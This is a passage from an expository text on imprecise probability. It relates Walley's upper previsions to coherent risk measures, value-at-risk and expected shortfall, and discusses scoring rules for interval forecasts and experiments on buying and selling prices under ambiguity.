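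Worst-case choice can also require a person to pay to avoid information. In the example of the two coin tosses with an unknown relation, a person has a single price of 50 for losing 100 units if the second toss lands heads. Suppose she faces this loss and will have a chance to get rid of it for 60 between the tosses.

If she does not see the first result, she values the loss at 50 and keeps it rather than pay 60. If she does see it, her interval dilates to 0–100 whichever way the coin landed, and she pays 60 to avoid the worst case. Because she can foresee this, she would pay up to 10 units not to see the result, even though seeing it is free.

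Deciding in advance to ignore the first toss would help her only if she could stick to that decision. After the toss, she would have to keep a loss with an upper prevision of 100 when she could get rid of it for 60, and she has no reason to do that if she chooses by the worst case. She pays in this example because she looks ahead, although looking ahead kept the merchant from refusing both deals.

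In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence to rules that require them to avoid it. Maximality and E-admissibility are both permissive in this way. After the first toss, they allow the merchant either to pay 60 or to keep the loss, so she need not expect the information to cost her anything. The drawback is that they also allow her to refuse both deals.

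Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that choice under this kind of uncertainty should aim at robustness, and that it may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions because what counts as robust depends on the context. This explains why the merchant abandons her plan. Before the coin toss, each possible deal protects her against the other, but afterwards only one is left. She still gives up an expected gain of 5 under every probability in her set.

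She could avoid all these problems by picking one probability distribution from her credal set and using it for every decision. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, she would price X at 27 and accept both deals, whether they came together, in turn or by the toss of a coin. But based on her judgements, she has no reason to prefer these probabilities to any others in the set. Two owners with the same evidence could follow this policy and set maximum premiums of 16 and 39 for the same insurance.

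### Offers outside the gap

None of this affects offers outside the gap. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that worst-case choice, maximality and E-admissibility all rule out an option when another is better under every probability in the set. The cargo's owner should therefore buy insurance at 12 and refuse it at 45. The optimist's rule and interval dominance give the same answers.

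If the premium is between 15 and 40, her decision depends on the rule she adds. Under worst-case choice she insures at any premium in that range, under the optimist's rule she never does, and under the midpoint rule she insures at premiums up to 27.5. Maximality and E-admissibility allow either choice.

New evidence can settle some of these offers without any extra rule. The harbour master's report of storms raised the lower prevision of the cargo from 15 to 21. A merchant who accepts that report is committed to buying the policy for 20, so she can no longer refuse both of the broker's deals. But the report doesn't settle whether the owner should pay the 25 the insurer wants.

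## How are upper previsions related to the risk measures used in finance?

If the owner pays 25, the insurer bears the cargo's loss X = (0, 30, 90) and must pay 90 units if the damage is severe. A regulator may therefore make the insurer hold money in reserve. A risk measure is a rule that sets this reserve for each position a firm might hold. The best-known theory of risk measures leads to the same functions as Walley's theory of upper previsions.

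### Four axioms for capital

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties for a risk measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* and called a measure with all four "coherent". For losses, the properties are monotonicity, translation equivariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity, which are the same four rules that Walley's conditions on D imply for prices.

Finance has its own reasons for these rules. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, Foellmer and Weber define the risk of a position as the amount of money a firm would have to add to make it acceptable. A regulator usually decides what is acceptable, rather than the person, as in Walley's theory.

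Suppose the regulator's rule gives 40 for the cargo, the same as the owner's upper prevision. The insurer has already received a premium of 25, so its position is X − 25. By translation equivariance, it must add 40 − 25 = 15 of its own money. Its position is then X − 40, which needs no further capital.

Subadditivity means that a firm never needs more capital for two positions together than for the same positions apart. Fröhlich and Williamson give the usual reason for requiring it, that a rule should not penalise diversification. Without subadditivity, a firm could also reduce its total capital requirement by splitting into two companies.

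### The equivalence theorem

Pelessoni and Vicig (2001) proved in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* that, on a linear space of bounded losses that includes the constants, a function is a coherent risk measure if and only if it is a coherent upper prevision.

The two lists of axioms share positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Walley's list has one other axiom, R(X) ≤ sup X, which follows quickly from the financial ones. Positive homogeneity gives R(0) = R(2 × 0) = 2R(0), so R(0) = 0. Since X never exceeds the constant sup X, monotonicity and translation equivariance give

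R(X) ≤ R(sup X) = R(0) + sup X = sup X.

The other direction follows from the envelope theorem, by which a coherent upper prevision is the largest expected loss over a credal set. Adding a constant c to a loss adds c to every expected loss, and lowering a loss in some states cannot raise any expected loss, so the upper prevision is translation equivariant and monotone.

Pelessoni and Vicig's own formula looks different because they follow the financial convention of counting gains as positive. They also allow for the time between setting the reserve and learning the outcome. If Y is the value of a position at a future date, and 1 unit invested safely today grows to r units by then, their formula is

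ρ(Y) = P̄(−Y/r).

The minus sign turns gains into losses, and dividing by r converts future money into today's money. If r = 1.02, the insurer needs 40/1.02 ≈ 39.2 units today to cover the cargo, before counting the premium. That sum, invested safely, grows to 40 by the time the ship arrives. When r is close to 1, dividing by it makes little difference.

The envelope theorem also has a counterpart in finance. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) states that, for bounded positions, every coherent risk measure is the worst expected result over some set of probabilities, called "generalized scenarios". Pelessoni and Vicig add that a scenario can be much simpler than a full probability distribution, because it only has to give an expected loss for each position the firm wants to assess.

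Their definition of a coherent risk measure also works for any list of positions, whereas Artzner and colleagues require a linear space. A real firm's positions rarely form a linear space, because it would have to contain every multiple of every position, including negative multiples. On a short list, the four axioms can hold even when the prices conflict, as with the earlier prices of 40 and 88.

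Game-theoretic probability starts from the bets open to a gambler. According to *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025), its upper expectations are the same as financial risk measures, except for a minus sign and the inclusion of infinite values. Here "risk measure" has a broader meaning, requiring only monotonicity and translation equivariance.

Fröhlich and Williamson see the agreement between Walley and finance as evidence that coherence is well founded, because Walley was writing about rational choice and the finance researchers about capital. The agreement is only moderate support, because both theories assume that the set of acceptable positions is closed under addition and scaling, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Walley does measure losses in units meant to justify this assumption, whereas a regulator measures them in money.

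### Value-at-risk can lead to a sure loss

The two most popular risk measures are value-at-risk and expected shortfall, according to *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2021). The 95% value-at-risk of a loss is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding.

Suppose exactly one of 25 sealed containers holds spoiled goods, with each equally likely to be the one. A firm insures every container for 100 units. Each policy has a 0.04 probability of costing the firm 100 and otherwise costs nothing, so its 95% value-at-risk is 0. If the firm charges that price for each policy, it receives nothing and is certain to pay out 100.

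Pelessoni and Vicig prove a general version of this result. When exactly one of several such losses must occur, value-at-risk leads to a sure loss if and only if the tail it ignores is at least as probable as the most probable loss. The condition holds here because the tail is 5 per cent and each loss has a probability of 4 per cent.

A 97% value-at-risk leaves out only the worst 3 per cent of the loss distribution, so it avoids the sure loss. But it prices every policy at 100, for a total of 2,500 on a portfolio that will cost exactly 100. Someone who knew nothing about which container is spoiled would set the same prices, although the firm knows all 25 probabilities.

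More generally, value-at-risk avoids sure loss if there is at least one state in which no position has an extreme loss. For the 95% measure, this means that every position has a probability of more than 5 per cent of losing at least as much as it does in that state. Each position's value-at-risk then covers its loss there, so the total reserve covers the total loss. The 25 containers have no such state, because whichever one is spoiled, some policy has a loss that had a probability of only 4 per cent.

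Pelessoni and Vicig derive a simple sufficient condition from this. If there are m states, a tail probability below 1/m always avoids sure loss, because at least one state has a probability of 1/m or more and so can't fall in the tail of any position. With the cargo's three states, any tail probability below one third is safe. Large portfolios can depend on thousands of states, so meeting this condition would require an extremely small tail probability, but a larger one may also avoid sure loss.

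In Walley's theory, an opponent exploits inconsistent prices. Pelessoni and Vicig point out that a regulator and an insurer, unlike a bookmaker and a bettor, usually cooperate to avoid losses. But inconsistent prices can cause harm even when nobody is hostile. If the regulator shares liability for the insurer's debts, it also bears part of the certain loss of 100.

*Coherent estimation of risk measures* notes, however, that value-at-risk is subadditive for combinations of risks with elliptical distributions, such as the normal distribution, provided the tail probability is less than one half. Rare, large losses like those on the containers do not have elliptical distributions.

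### Repairing a risk measure

If a risk measure avoids sure loss, natural extension can make it coherent by lowering any price that exceeds what the other prices imply. The result is the highest coherent measure that never exceeds the original. For the containers at the 95% level, no such measure exists because the natural extension is minus infinity.

Even when natural extension works, the result may be unwelcome. In an example from Pelessoni and Vicig, scaled up here by 100, a firm faces a loss of 200 with probability 0.02 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.04, and the two cannot both occur. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of 0. Together, they have a 6% chance of costing at least 100, so their combined value-at-risk is 100, which violates subadditivity.

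Natural extension reduces the combined figure to 0, because a firm that would take on each loss for nothing must also take on both for nothing. A regulator who worries about a 6 per cent chance of a large loss is unlikely to see this as an improvement. Pelessoni and Vicig therefore consider a regulator who refuses to let any figure fall below the original value-at-risk. The smallest coherent correction then keeps the combined figure at 100 and raises the two separate figures until they add up to 100.

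Coherence does not determine how to divide the 100. The first loss is twice as large but half as probable as the second. If the regulator assigns 50 to each, the implied upper probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5, far above the known probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04.

Natural extension can also turn a crude rule into a useful one, as Fröhlich and Williamson show. Suppose a firm counts every unit of loss five times and ignores gains:

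V(X) = 5·E[max(X, 0)].

This gives 50 for a loss of 100 with probability 0.1, which is at least a possible price for a cautious firm. But it also gives 500 for a certain loss of 100. The rule avoids sure loss because V(X) is never less than the expected loss, and its natural extension is

R(X) = inf over c of {c + 5·E[max(X − c, 0)]}.

The firm separates a fixed amount c from the loss, prices it at face value, and applies the original rule to the rest. With c = 100, the price of the certain loss falls from 500 to 100. For the loss with probability 0.1, the best choice is c = 0, and the price stays at 50. This corrected rule is expected shortfall over the worst 20 per cent of cases.

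### A gap without ignorance

Fadina and colleagues cite the 2019 Basel rules for banks, which use expected shortfall over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. Using 20 per cent instead makes the arithmetic easier.

Suppose a firm knows that it will lose 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 10. In the worst 20 per cent of cases, it loses 100 half the time, so the upper value, the average loss over those cases, is 50. By conjugacy, the lower value is the average over the best 20 per cent of cases, which is 0.

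The envelope theorem gives the same two values. Fröhlich and Williamson describe the credal set of expected shortfall as all the reweightings of the known distribution that multiply no probability by more than a fixed factor. For the worst 20 per cent, that factor is 1/0.2 = 5. The probability of losing 100 can therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.5, or fall to 0, which only requires the probability of losing nothing to rise from 0.9 to 1. The firm sets the same prices for this loss as someone on a linear scale whose evidence puts the probability anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

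The gap of 50 comes from the firm's attitude to a known risk. By changing the fraction, the firm can give itself almost any gap without learning or forgetting anything:

| Worst fraction of cases | Lower value | Upper value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (the expectation) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 per cent | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 per cent or less | 0 | 100 | 100 |

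In the last row, the firm's prices are those of someone completely ignorant.

This is another case of hallucinated ambiguity. Fröhlich and Williamson give a good reason for introducing it on purpose: an estimate from limited data is never exactly right. They also cite the Turner Review, a British report on the 2008 financial crisis, which criticised excessive reliance on a single model built from past observations.

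More data can help distinguish the two kinds of gap. Suppose the firm's estimate of 0.1 comes from 998 past cases. In the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, the gap for this loss is 100 × 2/1000 = 0.2 units, and further cases would shrink it towards 0. The gap under expected shortfall would still be about 50 units after a million cases. If a firm keeps its worst fraction fixed as its records grow, doubt about those records cannot explain the whole gap.

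A coherent risk measure of this kind is also law invariant, so two losses with the same distribution have the same price. Fröhlich and Williamson observe that this property cannot be defined in Walley's general theory, because the theory has no underlying distribution.

Fadina and colleagues separate known risk from uncertainty about the model by giving the risk measure two inputs, a loss and a set of probabilities. Suppose one firm estimates the probability of losing 100 at 0.05 and another estimates it at 0.15. If both use expected shortfall over the worst 20 per cent of cases, they report 25 and 75. A cautious analyst who takes both estimates seriously reports 75. The table compares her prices with those of people who have fewer doubts or a linear scale.

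| | Probability exactly 0.1 | Probability from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scale | 10 and 10 | 5 and 15 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 20 per cent | 0 and 50 | 0 and 75 |

On its own, doubt about the probability produces a gap of 10, and the attitude to risk produces a gap of 50. Together they produce a gap of 75, more than the sum, because expected shortfall multiplies the doubtful part of the probability by five.

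Taking the worst case also means that adding a model to the set can never reduce the reported risk. Fadina and colleagues note that practitioners may not want this. If the analyst adds a third model in which the probability is 0.03, the worst case stays at 75, while the average over the models falls from 50 to about 38.

In machine learning, hallucinated ambiguity can be useful. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a numerical penalty for errors, on a set of examples. Fröhlich and Williamson replace the average with a coherent risk measure, so that the examples the model handles worst count for more. This is equivalent to minimising the worst expected loss over a set of distributions around the training data, which makes sense when the model will be used on different data. The same mathematics applies to fairness, where the concern is that errors fall mainly on one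 group. In their experiments, these measures gave more robust and more risk-averse models than the average did. They concentrate on spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of expected shortfall over different fractions and can be adjusted gradually between the average and a focus on the worst cases.

### When large losses cost more than proportionally

Positive homogeneity is doubtful for money, and in finance it can also fail because a large holding may be hard to sell at full price. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, give the example of a firm that has to sell a very large investment at once. It may have to accept a lower price per share than for a small sale, so ten times the holding can carry more than ten times the risk.

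A convex risk measure replaces positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a single weaker condition. For any weight λ between 0 and 1,

P̄(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λP̄(X) + (1 − λ)P̄(Y).

Pelessoni and Vicig prove an envelope theorem for these measures, which they call convex upper previsions. For losses, it reads

P̄(X) = sup over P of {E_P[X] − c(P)},

where c(P) is a penalty attached to the probabilities P. A coherent upper prevision gives every member of its credal set a penalty of 0. With a convex one, some probabilities can count for less than others without being excluded. The exponential certainty equivalent belongs to this family, with a penalty that grows as P moves away from the known distribution.

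Suppose the cargo's insurer assigns no penalty to the corner of the owner's credal set with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a penalty of 5 units to each of the other two corners. The expected loss is 30 at the unpenalized corner, and 15 and 40 at the other two. The upper value for the cargo is therefore the largest of 15 − 5, 30 and 40 − 5, which is 35. By conjugacy, the lower value is the smallest of 15 + 5, 30 and 40 + 5, which is 20.

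| Size of the loss | Lower value | Upper value | Gap | Upper value per cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the cargo | 3 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| The whole cargo | 20 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Ten times the cargo | 155 | 395 | 240 | 39.5 |

When losses are small, the fixed penalties outweigh the differences between the expected losses, so only the favoured probabilities matter. As losses grow, the penalties have less effect and the price per cargo approaches the owner's 40.

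The two numbers still work as prices, provided that the smallest penalty is 0. The price of a loss of zero is then 0, as centred convexity requires. Since zero is half of X plus half of −X, convexity gives

0 ≤ ½P̄(X) + ½P̄(−X),

so the lower value never exceeds the upper. A sure loss is also impossible, because every price is at least the expected loss under the probabilities with no penalty.

Without this condition, the insurer's prices can be strange. If the smallest penalty were 5, the insurer would pay 5 units to take on a loss of zero. Pelessoni and Vicig also describe an assessor who asks several experts and adds a safety margin to each answer. That assessor could demand more to take on a loss than the largest amount it could lose.

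Even in the centred case, the gap is no longer a fixed share of the stake. For a tenth of the cargo it disappears, although the insurer is still considering three different sets of probabilities. The price of a loss also depends on what the insurer already holds. The insurer prices the loss of the first cargo at 35, but taking on the same loss again adds 40, because the upper value of 2X is 75.

### Two prices without a linear scale

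Miranda and Zaffalon drop even the convexity requirement in their nonlinear theory. They define the two prices as before, and conjugacy still holds, but the lower price can now exceed the upper.

Their weakest rule adds only losses that are at least as good in every state as one a person already accepts. Under this rule, she can consistently accept every loss that brings a gain in at least one state. She would then take on the cargo for any payment above 0, since she would gain if the ship arrived undamaged. She would also pay any premium below 90 to be rid of it, since she would gain if the cargo were severely damaged. Her upper price is therefore 0 and her lower price is 90.

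Her rule does not commit her to making both trades together, but someone could make them with her one after the other. Miranda and Zaffalon show that the prices are in the right order for every loss exactly when no two acceptable losses add up to a sure loss. They impose this condition before reading the two numbers as buying and selling prices.

A gap of zero also implies less in this theory than in Walley's. In Walley's theory, a person with a single price for every loss has a linear prevision, so her prices are expectations under some assignment of probabilities. Miranda and Zaffalon give an example with two states in which a person has a single price for every loss, but her prices are not linear. Written as losses, (2, −1) has a price of 0, but half of it, (1, −1/2), has a price of 1/2. She is never undecided, yet no probabilities could produce her prices, because halving a loss would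 halve its expectation.

Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, takes a less radical approach and keeps an explicit utility function. This function converts each outcome into utility, and a linear functional then combines the utilities across states. The utility function represents a person's attitude to the outcomes and the functional represents her beliefs, so either can be changed without changing the other.

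The person in the earlier example has 200 units of wealth and logarithmic utility. She would need about 56.2 to take on a loss that is equally likely to be 0 or 100. If she had no other stake in the loss, she would pay about 43.8 for a contract that pays her its amount. The gap of 12.3 comes entirely from her utility function, because she assigns a single probability to each outcome.

But Wheeler's theorem provides only one linear functional, so it describes people whose beliefs are precise. It does not describe the cargo's owner, even on a linear scale, because she accepts a loss only if its expectation is at most 0 at all three corners of her credal set, and no single probability distribution would lead her to accept exactly the same losses. Describing her would require a set of functionals, and her two prices would then again combine the effects of her utility and of what she does not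 know about the voyage.

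## Do people's actual prices behave as the theory says?

To test any of these theories against people's behavior, researchers first need to find out a person's two prices. The simplest way is to ask the person, such as the cargo's owner, for the least she would accept to bear the loss and the most she would pay to be rid of it. But she may have reasons not to give the numbers she would act on.

De Finetti noticed this problem with single prices. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate it with someone whose fair price for a €1 contract on an event is 50 cents. She is confident that her opponent would value the contract at 75 cents, so she announces 70 and expects him to buy from her at that price. Such tactics are even harder to detect when people name two prices, because someone who announces a buying price below the most she would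 pay, or a selling price above the least she would accept, is still coherent and just looks less certain than she is.

### Offers at random prices

Experimenters often deal with this by using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. A buyer names her highest price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than hers, and otherwise there is no trade. Her answer affects whether she trades but not what she pays. If a ticket is worth exactly 25 to her and she names 30, she overpays whenever the draw falls between 25 and 30, and if she names 20, she misses bargains between 20 and 25.

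This argument assumes that she has a single price. Suppose the merchant with no stake in the ship names a highest price b for a policy that pays out the cargo's loss X, and the experimenter draws a price uniformly between 0 and 90. If the policy's expected payout is m, her expected gain is (mb − b²/2)/90, which is largest when b = m. But her judgements only place m between 15 and 40, so every price in that range is best under some probabilities in her credal set. If she chooses by the worst case, she names 15, her lower prevision. When she sells the cover, the same rule leads her to name 40, her upper prevision. The procedure therefore reveals both prices only if she follows a worst-case rule.

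Even this fails if she is paid for both answers. Her worst-case expected gain from the two tasks together is 19.3 if she names 15 as a buyer and 40 as a seller, but 22.8 if she names 40 for both, because the two trades then hedge each other better. The gap between her prices disappears from the data although her opinions have not changed.

### Why no single score works

With a scoring rule, there is no opponent to outwit. The rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a penalty. Under the Brier score, someone who states a probability of x pays (1 − x)² if the event occurs and x² if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability is p, her expected penalty is

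(x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x = p. A rule is strictly proper if the honest report is always the only best one, as it is here.

Seidenfeld and colleagues look for a similar rule for intervals. They first score an interval by whichever end is more favourable, so a report of p to q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event occurs and p² if it doesn't. The interval from 0 to 1 then never receives a penalty, and everyone would claim to be completely ignorant. Adding a penalty equal to the interval's width favours precise reports instead. A report of 0.25 to 0.75 then receives a penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while a precise report of 0.5 receives only 1/4.

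Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, real-valued score for interval forecasts is strictly proper. To see why, suppose that precise forecasts receive the Brier score, and that the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 receives the same penalty whether or not the event occurs. A precise forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the interval's penalty is 0.25 or more, a person whose true forecast is the interval does at least as well by reporting 0.5. If the penalty is less than 0.25, a person whose probability is exactly 0.5 does better by reporting the interval. If the interval's penalty depends on whether the event occurs, the same problem arises with some other precise forecast.

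Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a more negative result. If an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's credal set, then every report must receive the same score. This is because a completely ignorant person would have to do at least as well by admitting her ignorance as by naming any precise probability, whichever probability is correct, while someone who holds a precise probability would have to do at least as well by naming it as by reporting anything else.

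### Ways round the impossibility

One solution is to give up the single number. Seidenfeld and colleagues use separate scores for the lower limit x and the upper limit y:

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the lower limit | (1 − x)² | 1 + x² |
| Score for the upper limit | 1 + (1 − y)² | y² |

If the event has probability P, the expected lower score is 1 + x² − 2xP. The cargo owner's probability of damage lies between 1/2 and 2/3, so the worst case for this score is P = 1/2, and the best report is x = 1/2. For the upper score, the worst case is P = 2/3 and the best report is y = 2/3. She therefore reports both limits honestly if she follows the worst-case rule, whether she applies it to all reports or only to the E-admissible ones.

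Adding the two scores would again give people a reason to misreport. A completely ignorant person who honestly reports limits of 0 and 1 would receive a total penalty of 2, but she could reduce it to 1.5 by reporting 0.5 for both. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank reports lexicographically, comparing the scores for the lower limit first and using the scores for the upper limit only to break ties. The theorem does not apply to this ranking because each report is scored by a pair of numbers. It is hard to see how to pay people this way, though, because a payment would have to combine the two scores into one sum.

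Singh and colleagues instead involve the decision maker who will use the forecast. The decision maker reduces the reported credal set to a single probability by taking a weighted average of its extreme points, acts on that probability, and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. If the forecaster knew the weights in advance, she could report only the resulting average. The decision maker therefore announces only how the weights will be drawn, and draws them after the report. Singh and colleagues prove that this randomised score is strictly proper, provided that any weights might be drawn and each probability has a unique best action.

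The proof also assumes that the forecaster evaluates her own prospects with whatever weights the decision maker draws. Without this assumption, honesty can increase her expected penalty. Suppose the decision maker's loss is the squared error, every weighting is equally likely, and the forecaster is completely ignorant about the event. If she honestly reports 0 to 1, the decision maker acts on a random probability between 0 and 1, and her average penalty is 1/3 whether or not the event occurs. If she reports exactly 0.5, her penalty is 1/4 either way. Honesty is better only if she also lets each draw set her own probability, which lowers the average penalty to 1/6. A forecaster who sees no reason to adopt someone else's weights should still report 0.5.

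The third approach gives forecasters a weaker incentive to be honest. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) scores a forecast by the loss its user incurs after taking the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss under that forecast. The paper assumes that the probabilities of outcomes vary within a set, as in tosses of a series of differently biased coins, and judges a forecast by its worst expected score over that set. Reporting the true set is then never worse than reporting another, but it may be no better.

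For example, suppose the owner's triangular credal set is correct and insurance for the whole cargo costs 25. She insures whether she reports the triangle or equal probabilities, so both reports receive the same score. Now suppose she can insure only against minor damage, for 12. Under the triangle, her expected loss without insurance could be as high as 15, so she insures. Under equal probabilities it is 10, so she doesn't, and her worst expected loss is 15 instead of 12. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for any wrong credal set, there is some decision in which the right one does strictly better. One decision is not enough to elicit a credal set, but a forecaster who doesn't know which decision will follow has a reason to report the whole set.

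### A test with playing cards

Experiments on prices have mostly used direct questions or random offers. Smithson and Campbell tested the theory's interpretation of prices directly in *Buying and Selling Prices under Risk, Ambiguity and Conflict*, published in SIPTA's *Proceedings of the Sixth International Symposium on Imprecise Probability* (2009). They asked 88 people to imagine drawing one card from a deck of 100, with a prize of 10 Australian dollars for a winning card. They randomly assigned each person to name either the most she would pay to play or the least she would accept for a ticket she had been given for free.

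Each participant priced eleven games. In five, they knew how many cards would win. In three, they knew only that the proportion of winning cards was between 30 and 70 per cent, between 15 and 85, or between 0 and 100. In the other three, two previous players disagreed about the proportion; for instance, one put it at 30 per cent and the other at 70.

The theory gives clear predictions here if participants treat $10 as a small stake and base their credal sets on what they were told. For a ticket with a known probability of 1/2, both prices should be $5 and the gap should be zero. For the three decks with stated limits, the gaps should be $4, $7 and $10. Smithson and Campbell's statistical model gives these average prices:

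| | Buyers | Sellers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cards win | 4.26 | 4.65 | 0.39 |
| Only limits known | 3.14 | 3.92 | 0.78 |

Under the coding printed with the model, sellers' prices would be lower than buyers'. This contradicts the paper's text, so the table is based on the assumption that the two labels are swapped in the printed coding. Another of the paper's tests supports this reading.

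The gap doubled when the probability was unknown, as the theory predicts, but it was far smaller than the predicted $4 to $10. It also did not grow detectably with the spread of possible probabilities. Smithson and Campbell conclude that the betting interpretation does not explain the extra gap, and suggest that people see missing information as a defect in a gamble. When the previous players disagreed, the estimated gap was 0.65, but the 95 per cent interval for the increase over the known deck just includes zero.

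An even bigger problem for the theory is that sellers asked for less when they knew nothing about the deck. Under the theory, they should have asked for more, since every card might win. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened only because buyers' prices fell further, and both fell whichever way round the labels belong.

The average selling prices would also lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone owns a ticket that wins $10 on a winning card and another that wins $10 on any other card. If she sells each at the average price for the known deck, she gives up a certain $10 for $9.30. With the unknown decks, she gets only $7.84. The participants never priced the second ticket, but the games gave them no reason to value it more than the first. The averages also may not describe any one participant.

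The study's results need support from other experiments because no money changed hands, 78 of the 88 participants were friends or colleagues of Campbell, and every game with an unknown probability had the same prize and the same average chance of winning.

### Does ignorance widen the gap?

Eisenberger and Weber (1995), in *Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Risky and Ambiguous Lotteries*, used random offers to obtain buying and selling prices for lotteries with known and unknown probabilities. They also asked for short-selling prices, the amount a person would accept to issue a ticket and pay the prize herself if it wins. Participants clearly distinguished between the two kinds of lottery, but the average ratio of selling to buying prices was about the same for both. This counts against the prediction. If someone's prices fall from 4 and 6 to 2 and 3, for instance, the ratio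 stays the same but the gap in money halves.

*Pricing risk and ambiguity* (2012) reports the opposite result, a larger difference between selling and buying prices when probabilities were unknown. The size of the increase depended on whether participants evaluated lotteries with known and unknown probabilities side by side, and on whether each person took one role, buyer or seller, or both. A person's credal set for an urn should not depend on whether another urn is next to it. The effect of taking both roles is easier to reconcile with the theory, because the merchant who named 40 twice also had a reason to change her answers when she was paid for both.

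Most of these experiments concern prizes. For losses, *The Valuation of Insurance under Uncertainty* describes earlier results as mixed and hard to compare, because the studies used different settings, procedures and payments. Smithson and Campbell cite evidence that when a probability is unknown, insurers charge more and clients pay more for insurance. The insurers' behaviour fits the upper prevision. Walley's theory does not predict the clients' behaviour, since less knowledge lowers the premium that a person's judgements commit her to paying. But the theory allows it, and Maaß's rule for someone who already bears a loss would predict it, because ignorance raises the upper prevision.

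### Does the gap vanish when the probability is known?

The evidence supports the second half of the prediction less well. Birnbaum, Yeary and colleagues (2016) report that people state much lower buying prices than selling prices both for goods of uncertain value, such as used cars, and for gambles with stated probabilities and prizes.

Even on their own, buying prices are too low to fit a linear scale. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2011), in *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion*, offered 74 people a chance to win €50 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour. One urn held 20 red and 20 black balls, and the other held 40 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Four randomly selected people received €30 and played for real, either by direct choice or with random offers.

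On average, participants would pay about €13.50 for a draw from the known urn, although its expected value is €25. Ordinary risk aversion can hardly explain this, because someone with €1,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would pay €24.69. The average price for the unknown urn was about €8.

Participants also chose directly between the urns, and 15 preferred the unknown one. Six of these 15 priced the known urn higher, and the other nine priced both the same. In an earlier version with 59 students and hypothetical prices, 11 of the 22 who chose the unknown urn priced the known one higher.

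Walley's theory allows this apparent contradiction. Suppose someone has a single price of 25 for the known urn, and lower and upper prices of 10 and 40 for the unknown one. She will pay up to 25 for the known urn but only up to 10 for the unknown one. Neither urn is better under every probability in her credal set, however, so maximality still lets her choose the unknown one. Trautmann and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that people see the purchase price as money they could lose and dislike losses more than they like gains. The reversals disappeared in a further experiment where participants gave certainty equivalents and had no purchase price to compare against. This favours their explanation, because imprecise beliefs about the urn would not have changed with the question.

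### Ownership, suspicion and second thoughts

Sellers might also ask more because they have become attached to what they own. Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2025), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, check for this by using short-selling prices, where the seller issues the ticket and never owns it. These prices are also closer to the theory, because issuing a ticket means taking on an uncertain loss. Lewandowski and colleagues report that, in studies that separate the two effects, the evidence is weaker for attachment than for dislike of losses. But they also cite a 2023 finding that the gap is at most weakly correlated with dislike of losses, so that explanation is uncertain too.

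Caution towards better-informed traders could raise or lower prices. A ticket holder who suspects that the buyer knows the deck is full of winning cards may ask for more. If both sides instead suspect that the organiser has stacked the deck against ticket holders, both will value the ticket less, which would explain why sellers' prices fell in the card game. Trautmann and colleagues guarded against this second suspicion by letting participants pick the winning colour. Their buyers still paid less for the unknown urn, so suspicion of the organiser cannot fully explain buyers' lower prices.

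People may also be unsure how much they want the item. In a laboratory experiment with random offers, *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* found that the gap generally grew with uncertainty about the item's value and with uncertainty about the outcome. An option to renegotiate the trade afterwards reduced the gap when uncertainty about value was the cause. This suggests that some measured gaps partly reflect caution about a decision that is hard to undo.

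Strategic pricing is harder to rule out. Random offers remove the reason to bargain, but people used to opening low as buyers and high as sellers may still do so out of habit.

### Asking where people are unsure

Changing the size of the stake cannot separate imprecision from a dislike of losses that grows in proportion to the stake. Lewandowski and colleagues propose separating them by asking at which prices a person is sure she wants to trade, sure she doesn't, or unsure. This gives four price limits instead of two.

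The table compares how two people price a ticket that pays 100 units if a coin lands tails. The first is the person who prices the stranger's coin at 30 and 70, and the second knows that her coin is fair but counts every loss double. "Selling" here means issuing the ticket.

| | Surely buys up to | Surely won't buy from | Surely won't sell up to | Surely sells from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's coin, linear scale | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
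| Fair coin, losses count double | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 66⅔ |

Both people have a wide gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. The first is unsure about both trades at prices between 30 and 70, while the second is sure that she wants neither at prices between 33⅓ and 66⅔. On Walley's linear scale, the price at which a person becomes sure that she doesn't want to buy is also the price at which she becomes willing to sell, because both require the ticket to be worth no more than its price under every probability in her credal set. Experimenters can test this directly, but they can't infer it from the gap alone.

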